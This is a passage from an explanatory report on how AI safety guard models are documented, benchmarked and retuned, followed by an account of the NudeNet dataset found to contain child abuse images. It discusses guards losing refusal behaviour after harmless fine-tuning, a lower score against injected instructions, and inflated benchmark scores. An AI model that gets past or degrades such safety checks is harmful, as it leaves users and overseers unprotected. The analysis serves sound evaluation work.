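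| Google, ShieldGemma 2 | Gemma 3 4B IT | Described, not released | Not stated for training data | A few, plus a link to Gemma 3's card | Yes | None |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard | gpt-oss, in two sizes | Hardly described | Not stated | Two main ones | Yes, throughout | Online community for feedback |
| IBM Research, Granite Guardian 4.1 | Granite 4.1 8B | Described | DataForce | Several, some specific | Only on checking instructions | Links to a GitHub repository |
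| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Gemma-3-4B-it | Described, partly derived from public data | Names the platform, not the employer | None in the two subcards | Only an earlier guard, in a paper | None in the two subcards |

These guards are well documented compared with public models in general. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, which found that only 14% disclosed their training datasets and 18% reported anything about bias.

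All five companies name the base model, which is the easiest item to disclose because four of them built their own. They are much vaguer about data. Google describes the fine-tuning data for the first ShieldGemma, which judges text, in one sentence that mentions synthetic internal data and "publicly available datasets". Readers need an outside source, such as the inventory by Wu and colleagues, to learn that one of those datasets was Anthropic's hh-rlhf.

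IBM is the only one of the five to name the firm that supplied its labellers, DataForce. It describes the labellers as socioeconomically diverse and says DataForce pays fairly, but its model card leaves out how IBM settled disagreements between them, which a buyer would also want to know. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2025), a research paper about an earlier version, explains that three labellers judged each sample and that IBM combined their votes in two ways. The version the paper calls strict marked a prompt unsafe if two of the three labellers did, and the relaxed version needed only one. The choice between them affects how cautious a guard becomes.

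The lists of weaknesses also differ in how useful they are to a buyer. Meta warns that judging defamation, intellectual property and election claims may require current facts that the guard lacks, so a news site would know to add another check. IBM Research states that it trained and tested Granite Guardian only in English. OpenAI admits that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the guard is slow and expensive to run on everything. By contrast, Google writes that "all the usual limitations for large language models apply" and refers readers to another card, but it does warn that ShieldGemma 2 is very sensitive to how the user words the safety policy.

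A guard's most important weakness sometimes appears in the model card's results but not in its list of limitations. On Meta's own test of chatbot answers, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of the unsafe ones in English but only 43% in seven other languages, two percentage points less than its predecessor. Meta summarises the new guard as matching or exceeding the old one overall.

NVIDIA's bias subcard for Nemotron 3 has two entries, one on how members of adversely affected groups took part in designing and testing the model, and one on measures against unwanted bias. NVIDIA answered "None" to both. The second answer seems inconsistent with the cultural adaptation of the v3 dataset, which could reasonably be called a measure against bias. NVIDIA may have filled in the form without much thought. Still, "None" is more useful than Google's statement that ShieldGemma 2 "met internal guidelines" on fairness,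 because a company that reads "None" knows it has to run its own bias tests. Google's statement includes neither figures nor the guidelines.

### What a test against the base model can show

Running the base model on the same test as the guard shows what fine-tuning improved or worsened, as it did for NVIDIA's V2 guard. OpenAI made this comparison throughout its report. In one test, the models had to apply several policies to each item and got credit only if every verdict was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% and the underlying gpt-oss model 32.5%. OpenAI also reported that a guard it keeps for internal use scored 52.2%.

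Comparison with the baseline also showed losses. In a test where a user's message tries to make the model break a rule set by its operator, the smaller model's score fell from 0.639 to 0.512 after fine-tuning. OpenAI considers this less important because it doesn't intend the guard to chat with users. That reasoning is fair but incomplete, because a guard regularly reads text written by attackers, and some of that text will contain instructions aimed at the guard. OpenAI's test doesn't show whether such instructions would change a verdict, but the lower score gives a buyer a reason to check.

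In Google's comparison for ShieldGemma 2, about a quarter of the images that plain Gemma 3 flagged as dangerous were harmless. Fine-tuning cut that to under 5%, but the share of dangerous images missed rose from 5.5% to 8.1%. The category had only about 500 test images, so the increase is roughly nine images and may be noise. A company that cares far more about misses than false alarms might still want to try both models.

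For Granite Guardian 4.1, IBM Research compared the guard with its base model only on how well each judges whether an answer follows instructions, such as a length limit. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on one such test from 0.569 to 0.844. On safety, IBM compared the guard only with earlier versions, and average F1 fell from 81 to 79. Without a safety score for the base model, a buyer can't tell what the safety training added.

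These comparisons can also mislead, because an untuned model may fail for lack of suitable instructions. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) tested a small Qwen model before and after turning it into a guard. It missed 87% of harmful requests in an English test before tuning and about 21% afterwards. They caution that the prompt and scoring method also changed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of fine-tuning alone.

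### Why a good score can mislead a buyer

Google, OpenAI and IBM all report F1 scores on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts. Google's largest text version of ShieldGemma scored about 73, OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-safeguard 80, and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1, without its reasoning mode, 78. These scores aren't directly comparable because the companies ran the test differently. Google reports an "optimal" F1, apparently at whichever threshold gave the best result, while OpenAI wrote a short policy for the test. Such choices can change a score substantially. Meta's smallest Llama Guard 3 scored 45 when Padhi and colleagues tested it and 18 when Oblakov and colleagues did.

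The more serious problem is that developers draw training and test data from the same few public collections. If a guard saw some of the test prompts during training, its score partly measures memory. Suppose a guard catches 98% of the harmful prompts it has seen before and 80% of new ones. If a fifth of the harmful prompts in a test come from its training data, it will score 83.6%, and the buyer will overestimate its performance on new prompts by 3.6 percentage points.

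A guard can also score higher on a test without having seen any of the test prompts, by learning the labeling conventions that a dataset's training and test portions share. A guard that learned from Aegis 2.0 to pass ambiguous items would do well on the Aegis test but would not suit a company that wants to block them.

Developers sometimes also train for the style of a test. To get harmless prompts that look harmful, Padhi and colleagues at IBM had a model write new ones in ten categories taken from the paper that introduced XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution. They then reported results on XSTest. This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, and they did not copy the test. But the score shows how the guard handles the kinds of confusion that XSTest covers, and a buyer's users may produce others.

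### A comparison of fifteen guards

An independent comparison would avoid some of these problems, and Oblakov and colleagues published something close to one in September 2026. They ran 35 public guards on 44 datasets, sorted into 19 groups, using the prompt format each guard's developer recommends. They then compared 15 in detail: the 11 with the best overall scores and four widely used guards that ranked lower.

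They also made one of the fifteen, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, and wrote three of the 19 groups of tests. They report that their guard came third of 35 overall but fifth without those three groups. They ran each guard only once, and nobody outside the team has repeated the detailed comparison. A low score can also mean that a guard defines harm differently from the test, which is why Meta declines to compare Llama Guard 4 with its competitors.

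On the Aegis 2.0 test, NVIDIA's Llama-based v3 guard had the highest score of the fifteen guards on prompts, with an F1 of 87, and the second highest on answers, with 86. Oblakov and colleagues reported both scores as measured but warned that the guard's training data, partly derived from Aegis 2.0, overlaps with the test portion. On ToxicChat, the same guard scored 51 and tied for ninth place. This lower score is consistent with the overlap having helped on Aegis, but the guard may simply have learned NVIDIA's definition of harm better than ToxicChat's.

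A warning like this depends on how well developers document their training data. Nemotron 3.5 scored 86 and 85 on the same two tests and got no warning, although it may have inherited some of the overlap through the v3 dataset. Other developers in the comparison trained on undisclosed in-house data, which outsiders cannot check. Twelve of the fifteen guards scored between 82 and 87 on the Aegis prompts, so a small unfair advantage could change the ranking.

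Oblakov and colleagues searched their training data for test material and found that at least 21.3% of the Aegis test prompts overlapped with it. Their guard's score stayed at 82.3 when they removed the 199 exact matches, and fell to 80.9 with a much stricter cut. So overlap didn't inflate the score by much, at least for this one small guard.

Their search could also miss translated prompts, because it compares words within one language. They found an overlap of 27.1% with a set of Russian attack prompts, but just 0.07% with an English translation of the same prompts. NVIDIA's v3 dataset consists largely of translations, so a search of this kind could easily miss leaks there too.

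The best protection is a test the developers have never used. Oblakov and colleagues set aside 156 Russian dialogues before development and ran the finished guard on them once. It flagged 40 of the 71 safe answers, or 56%, compared with 4% and 19% on two of the sets they had used during development. The 71 answers were few and unusual, since they continued role-play scenes from jailbreak attempts, but a buyer with unusual traffic is in much the same position. A company will probably learn more from testing a guard on a few hundred labelled examples of its own traffic than from any number on a model card.

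### How documentation changes from parent to child

Many models on Hugging Face, including guards, are modified versions of other models there. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the site and built family trees from the parent models that developers declare. The most downloaded model at the time was a classifier for explicit images, which is a kind of guard.

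When a parent model and a model derived from it both had cards, the derived model's card was on average about half as long, or roughly 5,000 characters shorter. About 30% of derived models had cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. A shorter card isn't necessarily worse, because a developer who changes one thing can describe that change and link to the rest. But automatically generated text is unlikely to describe a weakness found by testing the new model.

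A derived model's licence differs from its parent's in 15% of about 320,000 parent-child pairs, and the change is mostly towards looser terms. Developers often put the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licence on models derived from Google's Gemma, even though Gemma's terms require them to pass on its restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. NVIDIA is more careful and, in its safety subcard for Nemotron 3, refers users to Gemma's terms and prohibited uses alongside its own licence.

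Hobbyists' experiments probably account for much of this pattern, and large companies may document derived guards better. But even a large company can leave out information when it republishes another's guard. NVIDIA hosts a copy of Llama Guard 4, and its card, *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, gives the benchmark score as "Undisclosed", although Meta had disclosed it. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's card won't learn that the guard missed 57% of unsafe answers in languages other than English. NVIDIA does state that humans labelled the training data, a detail missing from Meta's card.

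### When somebody corrects the parent's card

When a base model's card documents a weakness, the developer of a guard built on that model can read it and warn users in the guard's own card. This works less well if the base model's developer discovers the weakness a year after the guard's card is written.

Suppose Google found that Gemma 3 often misreads threats in one language and corrected Gemma 3's card. The cards of models built from it would not change, because each model on Hugging Face has its own card, which its owner has to edit. A reader of the ShieldGemma 2 card might still find the correction, because Google links to Gemma 3's card for general limitations. NVIDIA would have to notice the change, work out whether it affects Nemotron 3.5 and rewrite its own card. A company that had downloaded the guard months earlier would then have to reread the card, which it has little reason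 to do. Laufer and colleagues studied a single snapshot of Hugging Face, so their data can't show how often corrections reach the cards of derived models or the companies that use them.

Copied cards and misdirected links add to the problem. Meta's official card for Llama Guard 4 is on GitHub, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, but many users will read the version on Hugging Face. Another account has re-uploaded *Llama Guard 4 12B* with the text of Meta's card, and that copy would not change if Meta corrected its own. On its page for *Granite Guardian 3.0 8B*, NVIDIA disclaims ownership and links to the card for Granite-3.0-8B-Base, which is neither the guard nor the instruction-tuned model IBM made it from.

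Hugging Face already has most of what it needs to pass on corrections. It keeps each card as a file with a revision history, and developers can declare a model's parent in machine-readable form, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The site could therefore find every declared descendant of a corrected model and put a notice on each one's page. It already shows similar notices for updates. The page for IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.1 8B* has a banner that sends users to version 3.3. IBM has since replaced that version with 4.1, according to IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models*.

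Automatic notices are a good idea and would cost little compared with retraining a guard, but they depend mainly on accurate links between models. *When Models Meet Users* cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one important metadata field missing or wrong. Meta names Llama 4 Scout in the text of Llama Guard 4's page, but the page's family tree shows only one compressed copy of the guard and no parent, so an automatic notice about Scout would probably never reach the guard. Longer chains have more links that could be missing or wrong, and according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads go to models at least two steps removed from the original.

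Someone would also have to decide which edits warrant a notice, because users notified of every corrected typo will soon ignore all notices. The base model's developer is best placed to decide, but a voluntary card does not oblige it to.

Users would still learn from a notice only that the parent model has a weakness, and fine-tuning can remove a weakness or create a new one. To make Llama Guard 4, Meta discarded sixteen of the seventeen "experts", or parallel sub-networks, in each of Llama 4 Scout's mixture-of-experts layers and trained what was left. If someone found a fault in Scout, even Meta would have to test the guard to know whether it had the same fault.

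## When a customer fine-tunes the guard again

A company that downloads a guard can fine-tune it again on its own examples to recognise, for example, prohibited investment advice or the slang of a particular game. The company may not have to run the model itself. Cloudflare hosts a copy of Meta's Llama Guard 3, and its page for the model, *llama-guard-3-8b*, lists support for LoRA, so a customer can attach its own adapter. Either way, the scores on the developer's model card no longer describe the guard in use, and usually only the customer can produce new ones.

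### An experiment on three guards

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, tested what happens when the extra training contains nothing harmful. They used LoRA to train Ai2's WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and the two-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 on 2,000 random examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Each guard went through the examples three times, in fewer than 200 updates of the adapter.

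They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and sorted its output by keywords. Text that explicitly declined counted as a refusal, text that supplied harmful content counted as compliance, and everything else counted as "ambiguous". The last column below shows refusals when they added their own protective method to the training.

| Guard | Refusals before | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with protection |
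|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 17 of 20 (85%) | 0 (0%) | 15 (75%) |
| WildGuard | 7 of 20 (35%) | 1 (5%) | 4 (20%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 of 20 (5%) | 3 (15%) | 5 (25%) |

Hossain and colleagues attribute the losses to how a guard stores what it has learned. A language model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space. Training a guard moves harmful and harmless prompts into different regions of that space. They think a specialised guard separates these regions along only a few directions, whereas a chat model spreads the distinction more widely. Training for another task does nothing to preserve those few directions, so it can erase the distinction even if the new data contains no harmful examples. In Granite Guardian, the distance between the centres of the harmful and harmless groups fell from 12.19 to zero.

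Their method tries to prevent this damage during fine-tuning. It records the original guard's internal response to 80 prompts, half of them harmful, and finds 32 directions that separate the two halves. Training then minimises

total loss = task loss + λ × drift penalty

The task loss measures errors on the new examples. The drift penalty grows with the square of how far the guard's responses have moved along the 32 directions. λ rises when the new task conflicts with the penalty.

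The method preserved most of Granite Guardian's refusals but only about half of WildGuard's, and Llama Guard 3 had no loss to prevent. Hossain and colleagues don't state whether the 20 test prompts overlap with the prompts used in the penalty, which would inflate the results. They also give no score for the new task, which a customer would want because a large enough penalty would protect the guard by stopping it from learning anything.

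### What the refusal rates measure

Before any retuning, Llama Guard 3 "refused" one harmful prompt in 20. Yet Meta's model card, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, reports that it caught 94% of the harmful English prompts in the company's own test. The figures are so far apart because guards are meant to label prompts, not refuse them. Llama Guard 3 writes "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the categories of harm. WildGuard writes three yes-or-no lines, as Ai2's *Model Card for WildGuard* shows, and Granite Guardian 3.0 writes "Yes" for unsafe and "No" for safe. None of these labels is a refusal, so a guard that judged all 20 prompts correctly could count as 100% ambiguous.

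Granite Guardian's 17 refusals probably came from the chat model that IBM built it from. A chat model refuses harmful requests, and the guard might still do so when given a request without the template that asks for a verdict. Hossain and colleagues don't state which template they used. IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 3.1 2B* (2024), the model card for the next version, restricts the guard to its yes-or-no mode and warns that other uses may produce harmful output. If the test went outside that mode, it measured how much of the chat model's refusal training remained in the guard, not how well the guard classifies.

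The sample is also very small, and zero refusals in 20 prompts is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. WildGuard's drop amounts to six prompts and Llama Guard 3's rise amounts to two, which could easily be chance. Granite Guardian's fall from 17 to zero is far too large to be chance, but it could still reflect a faulty training run. After the tuning, its internal response was nearly the same for every prompt. That fits the explanation about lost directions, but also a numerical error that broke the model. Hossain and colleagues report one result per guard, and repeating the run would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

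This explanation fits the other two guards less well. On a measure of how closely a retuned guard's internal geometry matches the original, where 1 is a perfect match, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 both scored 0.83, yet refusals fell in one and rose in the other. WildGuard's two groups of prompts also became slightly better separated relative to their spread. The evidence that this geometry predicts a guard's behaviour therefore comes mostly from Granite Guardian.

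A larger test gives firmer evidence about WildGuard. Hossain and colleagues ran it on harmful prompts from four public collections (about 390 prompts, judging by the percentages) and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the results. After ordinary fine-tuning, the attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, increasing in all four collections. With the protective method it was 3.6%, lower than for the original guard. But because every prompt was harmful, WildGuard's own labels would have been enough to count its misses. The use of a judge suggests that the guard was again tested as a chatbot. The test also included no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether the protected guard raises more false alarms.

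A short round of training on harmless text can change how a guard responds to harmful prompts, in one case drastically, and a customer who inspected the training data would have found nothing alarming. This is a narrower finding than the paper's conclusion that harmless fine-tuning "catastrophically destroys" a guard's internal sense of harm. The experiment doesn't show how many harmful prompts a retuned guard would miss in a product, or that guards are more fragile than chat models. Hossain and colleagues compare Granite Guardian's 85-point fall with a fall of about 55 points in earlier work on chat models, but refusing is part of a chat model's job, not a guard's.

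If a retuned guard produces gibberish, the customer can at least notice. IBM Research's sample code marks any output other than yes or no as "Failed", and the product can then block the message. A guard that still answers "No" in the right format but is wrong more often would be much harder to spot.

### Fine-tuning on labelled examples

Alpaca is a poor stand-in for the data a sensible customer would use. It teaches a model to answer requests, whereas a bank adapting a guard would more likely train it on messages labelled safe or unsafe. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that the choice of data matters for chat models too. Two studies that used labelled data found no collapse comparable to Granite Guardian's.

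Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FinGuard*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on about 496,000 labelled samples to detect violations of Chinese financial rules, then trained it further on prompts it had generated. On general safety tests, FinGuard's average F1 was 81.0 for prompts and 82.4 for answers, slightly above the untuned model's 79.2 and 79.6. However, they started from a general-purpose model, which had less general safety performance to lose than a finished guard. Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba trained for general safety, scored between 85 and 87 on the same tests. A bank that replaced it with FinGuard would catch many more financial violations but probably miss a few more general safety threats.

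In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) updated a finished guard, Llama Guard 3, in ten separate trials, each with about 50 labelled examples of a new kind of attack. After each update they tested it on 954 ordinary prompts, and its F1 was always between 77 and 81. Because the trials used so few examples, a customer with thousands can't count on the same stability. They also updated a much smaller guard of their own, which scored 85 on ordinary prompts after LoRA and 80 after full fine-tuning.

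### Comparing three versions to locate a fault

When a retuned guard misses something, the customer can often find out which stage introduced the weakness by running three models on the same examples: the base model, the guard as released and the guard as retuned. The examples need reliable labels and should be new to all three models. Some should be harmless, to show whether a model avoids misses only by flagging everything.

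Suppose a bank has fine-tuned a guard again and finds it weak on three kinds of harmful message. It collects 100 messages of each kind and counts how many each model catches. The figures here are invented.

| Kind of harmful message | Base model | Guard as released | Guard as retuned | Where the weakness entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats in Portuguese | 40 | 42 | 41 | Base model |
| Veiled threats in English | 80 | 50 | 51 | Guard maker's tuning |
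| Encouragement of self-harm | 75 | 90 | 55 | Bank's tuning |

The base model was poor at detecting threats in Portuguese, and neither round of tuning helped. It was good at detecting veiled threats until the guard's maker tuned it, perhaps on badly labelled examples. The maker's tuning improved its detection of self-harm messages, but the bank's tuning then left it worse than the base model. The sample is too small for a difference of one or two messages, such as 40 versus 42, to be meaningful.

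The bank should also compare the models message by message, because changes that cancel out don't show up in the totals. The retuned guard missed 45 of the self-harm messages. Suppose the released guard had caught 37 of those, only the base model had caught another two, and all three models had missed the other six. Then 37 of the misses come from the bank's tuning, two from the maker's tuning, and six from the base model.

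These counts show where a weakness entered, but not who should answer for it. The base model's developer may never have offered its model as a judge of Portuguese threats. The guard's maker did offer its model as a safety filter, and could have run the same test before releasing it. The bank could have run the test before putting the guard into its product, and under EU law, retuning the guard can give the bank some of a developer's duties and liability.

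### Where the comparison fails

The method is of little use when the base model can't do the task at all. Qwen3-8B scored an F1 of only 16.7 on prompts in Dou and colleagues' financial test, compared with 90.2 for FinGuard. Qwen3-8B missed most violations, so it would probably also miss any kind of loan fraud that FinGuard missed. That wouldn't be evidence that FinGuard had inherited the weakness.

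Unsuitable instructions can also lower the base model's score, as may have happened with the Qwen model behind HiveTraceGuard-Pro. Meta built Llama Guard 3 from the pretrained version of Llama 3.1, which continues text and may not follow an instruction to reply "safe" or "unsafe". The chat version would follow it more reliably, but it has had extra training that the guard never had. If tests find the same gap in several guards built from one base model, the gap probably comes from that model, unless the guards also share training data.

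After retuning, a guard can miss more harmful items because its scores have shifted, even if it still ranks harmful items above harmless ones as well as before. Llama Guard 3 gives a probability that an item is unsafe, and the customer chooses the threshold for flagging it. If retuning lowered every score by 0.2, the guard would miss more harmful items at the old threshold of 0.5, but a threshold of 0.3 would restore its old performance. The bank should therefore compare the models at several thresholds before it blames anyone's training data.

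Some faults have more than one source. In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) found that a fine-tuned security classifier had inherited its base model's way of deciding and also acquired blind spots that the base model lacked.

The comparison also attributes a weakness to whoever trained the model just before the weakness appeared, even if an earlier party made the guard easy to damage. Hossain and colleagues gave three guards the same training, and IBM's Granite Guardian changed far more than the other two. If that result holds up, a bank that retuned Granite Guardian would have triggered the failure, but IBM would have supplied an unusually fragile guard. IBM could detect the fragility by retuning its own guard on a few harmless datasets, and could then put a warning on the model card. The bank could detect the damage by repeating its safety tests before launch. Repeating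 those tests takes less work and would be enough to keep the damaged guard out of the product, so the bank would deserve most of the blame for deploying it.

### Adapting a guard without retraining it

A customer can avoid much of this by leaving the guard's weights unchanged. Granite Guardian 3.3, a later version from IBM, accepts criteria written by the customer, much as Nemotron 3.5 accepts a written policy. *LiSA* (2026) describes a system that keeps the guard fixed and derives policies from the failures users report. The method in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) adds a deploying company's own rule to an existing guard, and in the best case it caught 81% of the unsafe items the guard had missed. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) warns that training one guard on new threats can make it worse at detecting old ones. It proposes a separate specialist model for each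 new threat, with a router that chooses which model checks each message.

Such additions also make faults easier to locate, because the customer can turn them off and run the missed message through the released guard alone. If the guard catches it, the addition caused the miss. A router can also cause errors by sending a message to the wrong specialist, but the customer can check for that by running the message through every specialist.

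## NudeNet: abuse images in a dataset for detecting nudity

Testing a guard's verdicts doesn't reveal all of its defects. NudeNet is a free guard that detects nudity in images. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that works against child sexual exploitation, announced that the dataset behind NudeNet's classifier contained images of child sexual abuse. Those images may not have affected how well the classifier worked, but its author had trained it on photographs that nobody should have had and had made them available for anyone to download.

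### How the images came to light

One engineer, Praneeth Bedapudi, made both the dataset and the classifier. In his launch note, on Product Hunt's *Do you use NudeNet?*, he mentions two months spent collecting and curating the data. The dataset contained more than 700,000 images from social media, image-hosting services and pornography sites. From June 2019 anyone could download it through Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data.

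The problem came to light by accident six years later. Mark Russo, an independent developer, was writing an app that detects explicit images on the user's own device, and he wanted to test it on NudeNet's data. 404 Media reported in *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material) that he unzipped the dataset into his Google Drive. On 31 July 2025 Google suspended his account, which cut him off from 14 years of email and from the services that ran his apps. Russo appealed the same day, explaining where the images came from, but Google rejected that appeal and a second one. It restored the account only after 404 Media asked about the case, and conceded that it should have recognised during its review that the upload was not malicious.

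Russo had meanwhile tipped off the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which compared a digital fingerprint of each image in the dataset, called a hash, with those of known abuse images. Its staff also reviewed images by hand. The Centre's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images that the Centre knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims, including Canadian and American survivors. Some showed sexual acts involving children and teenagers.

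The Centre searched only for abuse material it already knew of, so the true number may be higher. It sent a removal notice to Academic Torrents, which took the dataset down.

### How far NudeNet had spread

The Centre found more than 250 academic works that had cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. It looked more closely at 50 of them and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the classifier or model. The Centre doesn't explain how it chose the 50, but if they were typical, about 65 of the 250 works used the images and about 145 used the classifier or model.

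Researchers who used the images had presumably kept abuse material on their computers. Those who used only the classifier may never have received any of the images and would have had little reason to ask about them.

It is less clear whether today's NudeNet was trained on the same images. The original classifier judged a whole picture, while the current version, from July 2024, marks individual body parts. *Lightweight Nudity Detection*, Bedapudi's page for the software package, names the base model, Ultralytics' YOLOv8, but not the training data. A request for details of the detector's training data had gone four months without a reply, according to Ecosyste.ms' *notAI-tech/NudeNet issues and pull requests*.

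Researchers continued to use NudeNet after the Centre's announcement. *SHIFT* (April 2026) uses the July 2024 version to count exposed body parts in generated images. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (November 2026) calls NudeNet a "legacy" detector and applies a stricter threshold because NudeNet raises many false alarms, but still reports its scores.

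*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) uses NudeNet to guide the retraining of image generators so that they stop producing nudity. With one technique, this cut the number of images that NudeNet itself counted as nude from 227 to 18 in 4,000. The retrained generator contains none of NudeNet's images or code, but NudeNet's outputs helped to set its weights. A recall of every model NudeNet had influenced would have to include such generators, although nobody could say how much the original dataset still influenced them.

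### Why the removal notice could not recall it

Academic Torrents distributes files with BitTorrent, a system in which people download pieces of a file from one another's computers. According to the site, users can share a file "for a day or a year". The site can delete its listing for the dataset, but it can't erase copies people have already downloaded or stop them from sharing those copies.

No one had a list of people to warn, either. BitTorrent delivers files using a computer's network address, not the user's name or email, and most addresses from 2019 would be useless by now. The closest substitute is the Centre's collection of 250 academic works. Someone could contact their authors, but that would miss developers such as Russo, who don't publish papers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1349* records the case, but only people who look for it will find it.

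Removing the images from the dataset also leaves the trained classifier unchanged. During training, each image slightly adjusts the model's weights, and its effects mix with those of every other image. The dependable remedy is to train a new model without the abuse images and persuade users to replace the old one. A company would first need to know that it had the old model, perhaps from a component list that names training datasets. It could easily miss the model because hobbyists and developers build NudeNet into other tools, such as an extension that censors the output of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

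The case for recalling the classifier is weaker than the case for recalling the images. Anyone who keeps the dataset keeps photographs of real victims, while the classifier produces only labels and scores. The images the Centre found made up about one in a thousand of those in the dataset, so they probably had little effect on the scores. An image generator is more dangerous because it can produce new abuse images, and the EU's ban on systems that do so without effective safeguards targets generators. But low risk doesn't settle whether people should use the classifier. *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* (Maiberg, 2025) quotes Hany Farid, who developed the image-matching tool PhotoDNA. Farid points out that the victims almost certainly never agreed to this use of their images, and argues that even a noble purpose doesn't justify it.

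Bedapudi could at least have warned users on the package page. In May 2026 the page had no notice about the finding, only a request for new maintainers because he was busy with other things. In an online discussion of Russo's suspension, someone identifying himself as NudeNet's author wrote that he had been an engineer with one year's experience, working in his free time, and could not possibly have reviewed all the images himself. He now wondered whether he should have published the data at all.

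### How LAION repaired a much larger dataset

LAION-5B is an index of more than 5.8 billion web images and their captions, compiled by the German non-profit LAION. Developers used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported hundreds of known abuse images in LAION-5B, in *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The researchers relied mainly on hash matching and did not view the abuse images. They reported the web addresses to the Canadian Centre and to its American counterpart, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

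LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December, as soon as it learned of the report, and urged everyone to delete or clean their copies. LAION (2024) complains that it heard of the findings from the press, only a day before Stanford published them, although Stanford had known about them for weeks or months. The complaint seems fair, since with private notice LAION could have removed the links before the publicity sent people looking for them.

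LAION took eight months to clean the dataset. The Canadian Centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation gave it about 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and web addresses, and Stanford supplied more. LAION already had hashes of the images in its index, which it had computed in early 2023 to protect against tampering, so it could compare the lists without opening a link or looking at a picture. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had found to be live, and released the result as Re-LAION-5B in August 2024.

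LAION also provided a safe way to clean existing copies. Researchers can compare an old copy with the index of the new version, Re-LAION-5B, and delete any entries missing from it. This doesn't reveal which few entries led to abuse images, because the new version also leaves out tens of millions of others, mostly ones that LAION's filters had rated as probably explicit. People who download Re-LAION-5B must now state their affiliation, so LAION has some record of whom to contact if another problem is found.

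NudeNet had no organisation behind it that could do this work. It would also have been harder to repair than LAION, which distributes only links. NudeNet's dataset consists of the pictures themselves, so someone would have had to handle the abuse images to remove them. Such images were also far more common in NudeNet. Those of known victims alone made up about one in 5,800 of its pictures, while LAION's matches were about one in 2.6 million links. Even a cleaned NudeNet would still be a public collection of nude photographs of people who had never agreed to be in it. Permanent withdrawal may have been the better outcome, as it was for 80 Million Tiny Images, an older collection that its maintainers withdrew after the audit described in *Automating Ambiguity* (2022).

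Even LAION could not recall the models that others had trained on its data. Stanford had urged developers to withdraw such models, and in 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, but this did not affect copies that people had already downloaded. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* tests generators including the slightly older Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was also trained on LAION's data.

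### Who could have known, fixed it or been made to act

| Party | Could it have known? | What could it have fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Bedapudi, as collector and as the classifier's author | Not by looking at every image, but possibly by asking a child-protection organisation to match them | He could withdraw the data, retrain the classifier and warn users |
| Academic Torrents, the host | Only by scanning uploads or receiving a complaint | It could remove the listing |
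| Researchers who used the images | By having them matched, or at least asking whether the collector had done so | They could delete their copies |
| Researchers and product makers who used only the classifier | Hardly, beyond asking about its training data | They could switch to another guard |
| Ethics boards | By asking where a project's data came from | They could withhold approval until someone checked it |

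Google belongs on this list too, although it had no part in making or distributing NudeNet. Its scanners found the images, and Russo, in an appeal, told the company which public dataset they came from. Google says it reports such material to NCMEC, which forwards reports to the police. There is no public sign that Google alerted Academic Torrents, and the Centre's notice led to the removal.

The law required these parties to do much less than they could have done. In the United States, where a non-profit runs Academic Torrents, an online service must report abuse images once it knows about them but doesn't have to search for them. In the EU, data protection law requires holders to delete such images immediately, as LAION (2023) pointed out after a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner. These rules cover the images but do not clearly require anyone to retrain the classifier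 or tell its users.

Maintainers can also limit what they answer for. In its announcement of Re-LAION-5B, LAION takes "full accountability" for the accuracy of its datasets, but in a disclaimer at the end it rejects responsibility for whatever the links lead to. LAION did more than the disclaimer committed it to, but victims could not have relied on it to do so.

Ethics boards and journals could have imposed their own conditions, but don't seem to have done so. In *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research* (2025), Cintaqia, Arya and colleagues reviewed 153 computer science papers that used real nude images. None discussed the consent of the people pictured, and most described neither protection against leaks nor a plan to delete the images. A board that asked about data sources would probably have questioned the projects that downloaded NudeNet's images. It could easily have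 approved the more numerous projects that used the classifier, since running a software package doesn't look like research on people.

No one appears to have compensated the victims. According to 404 Media, Russo is the only developer known to have lost an account over NudeNet and the only one known to have reported the dataset to an organisation that investigated it.

### Whether researchers can check for such images

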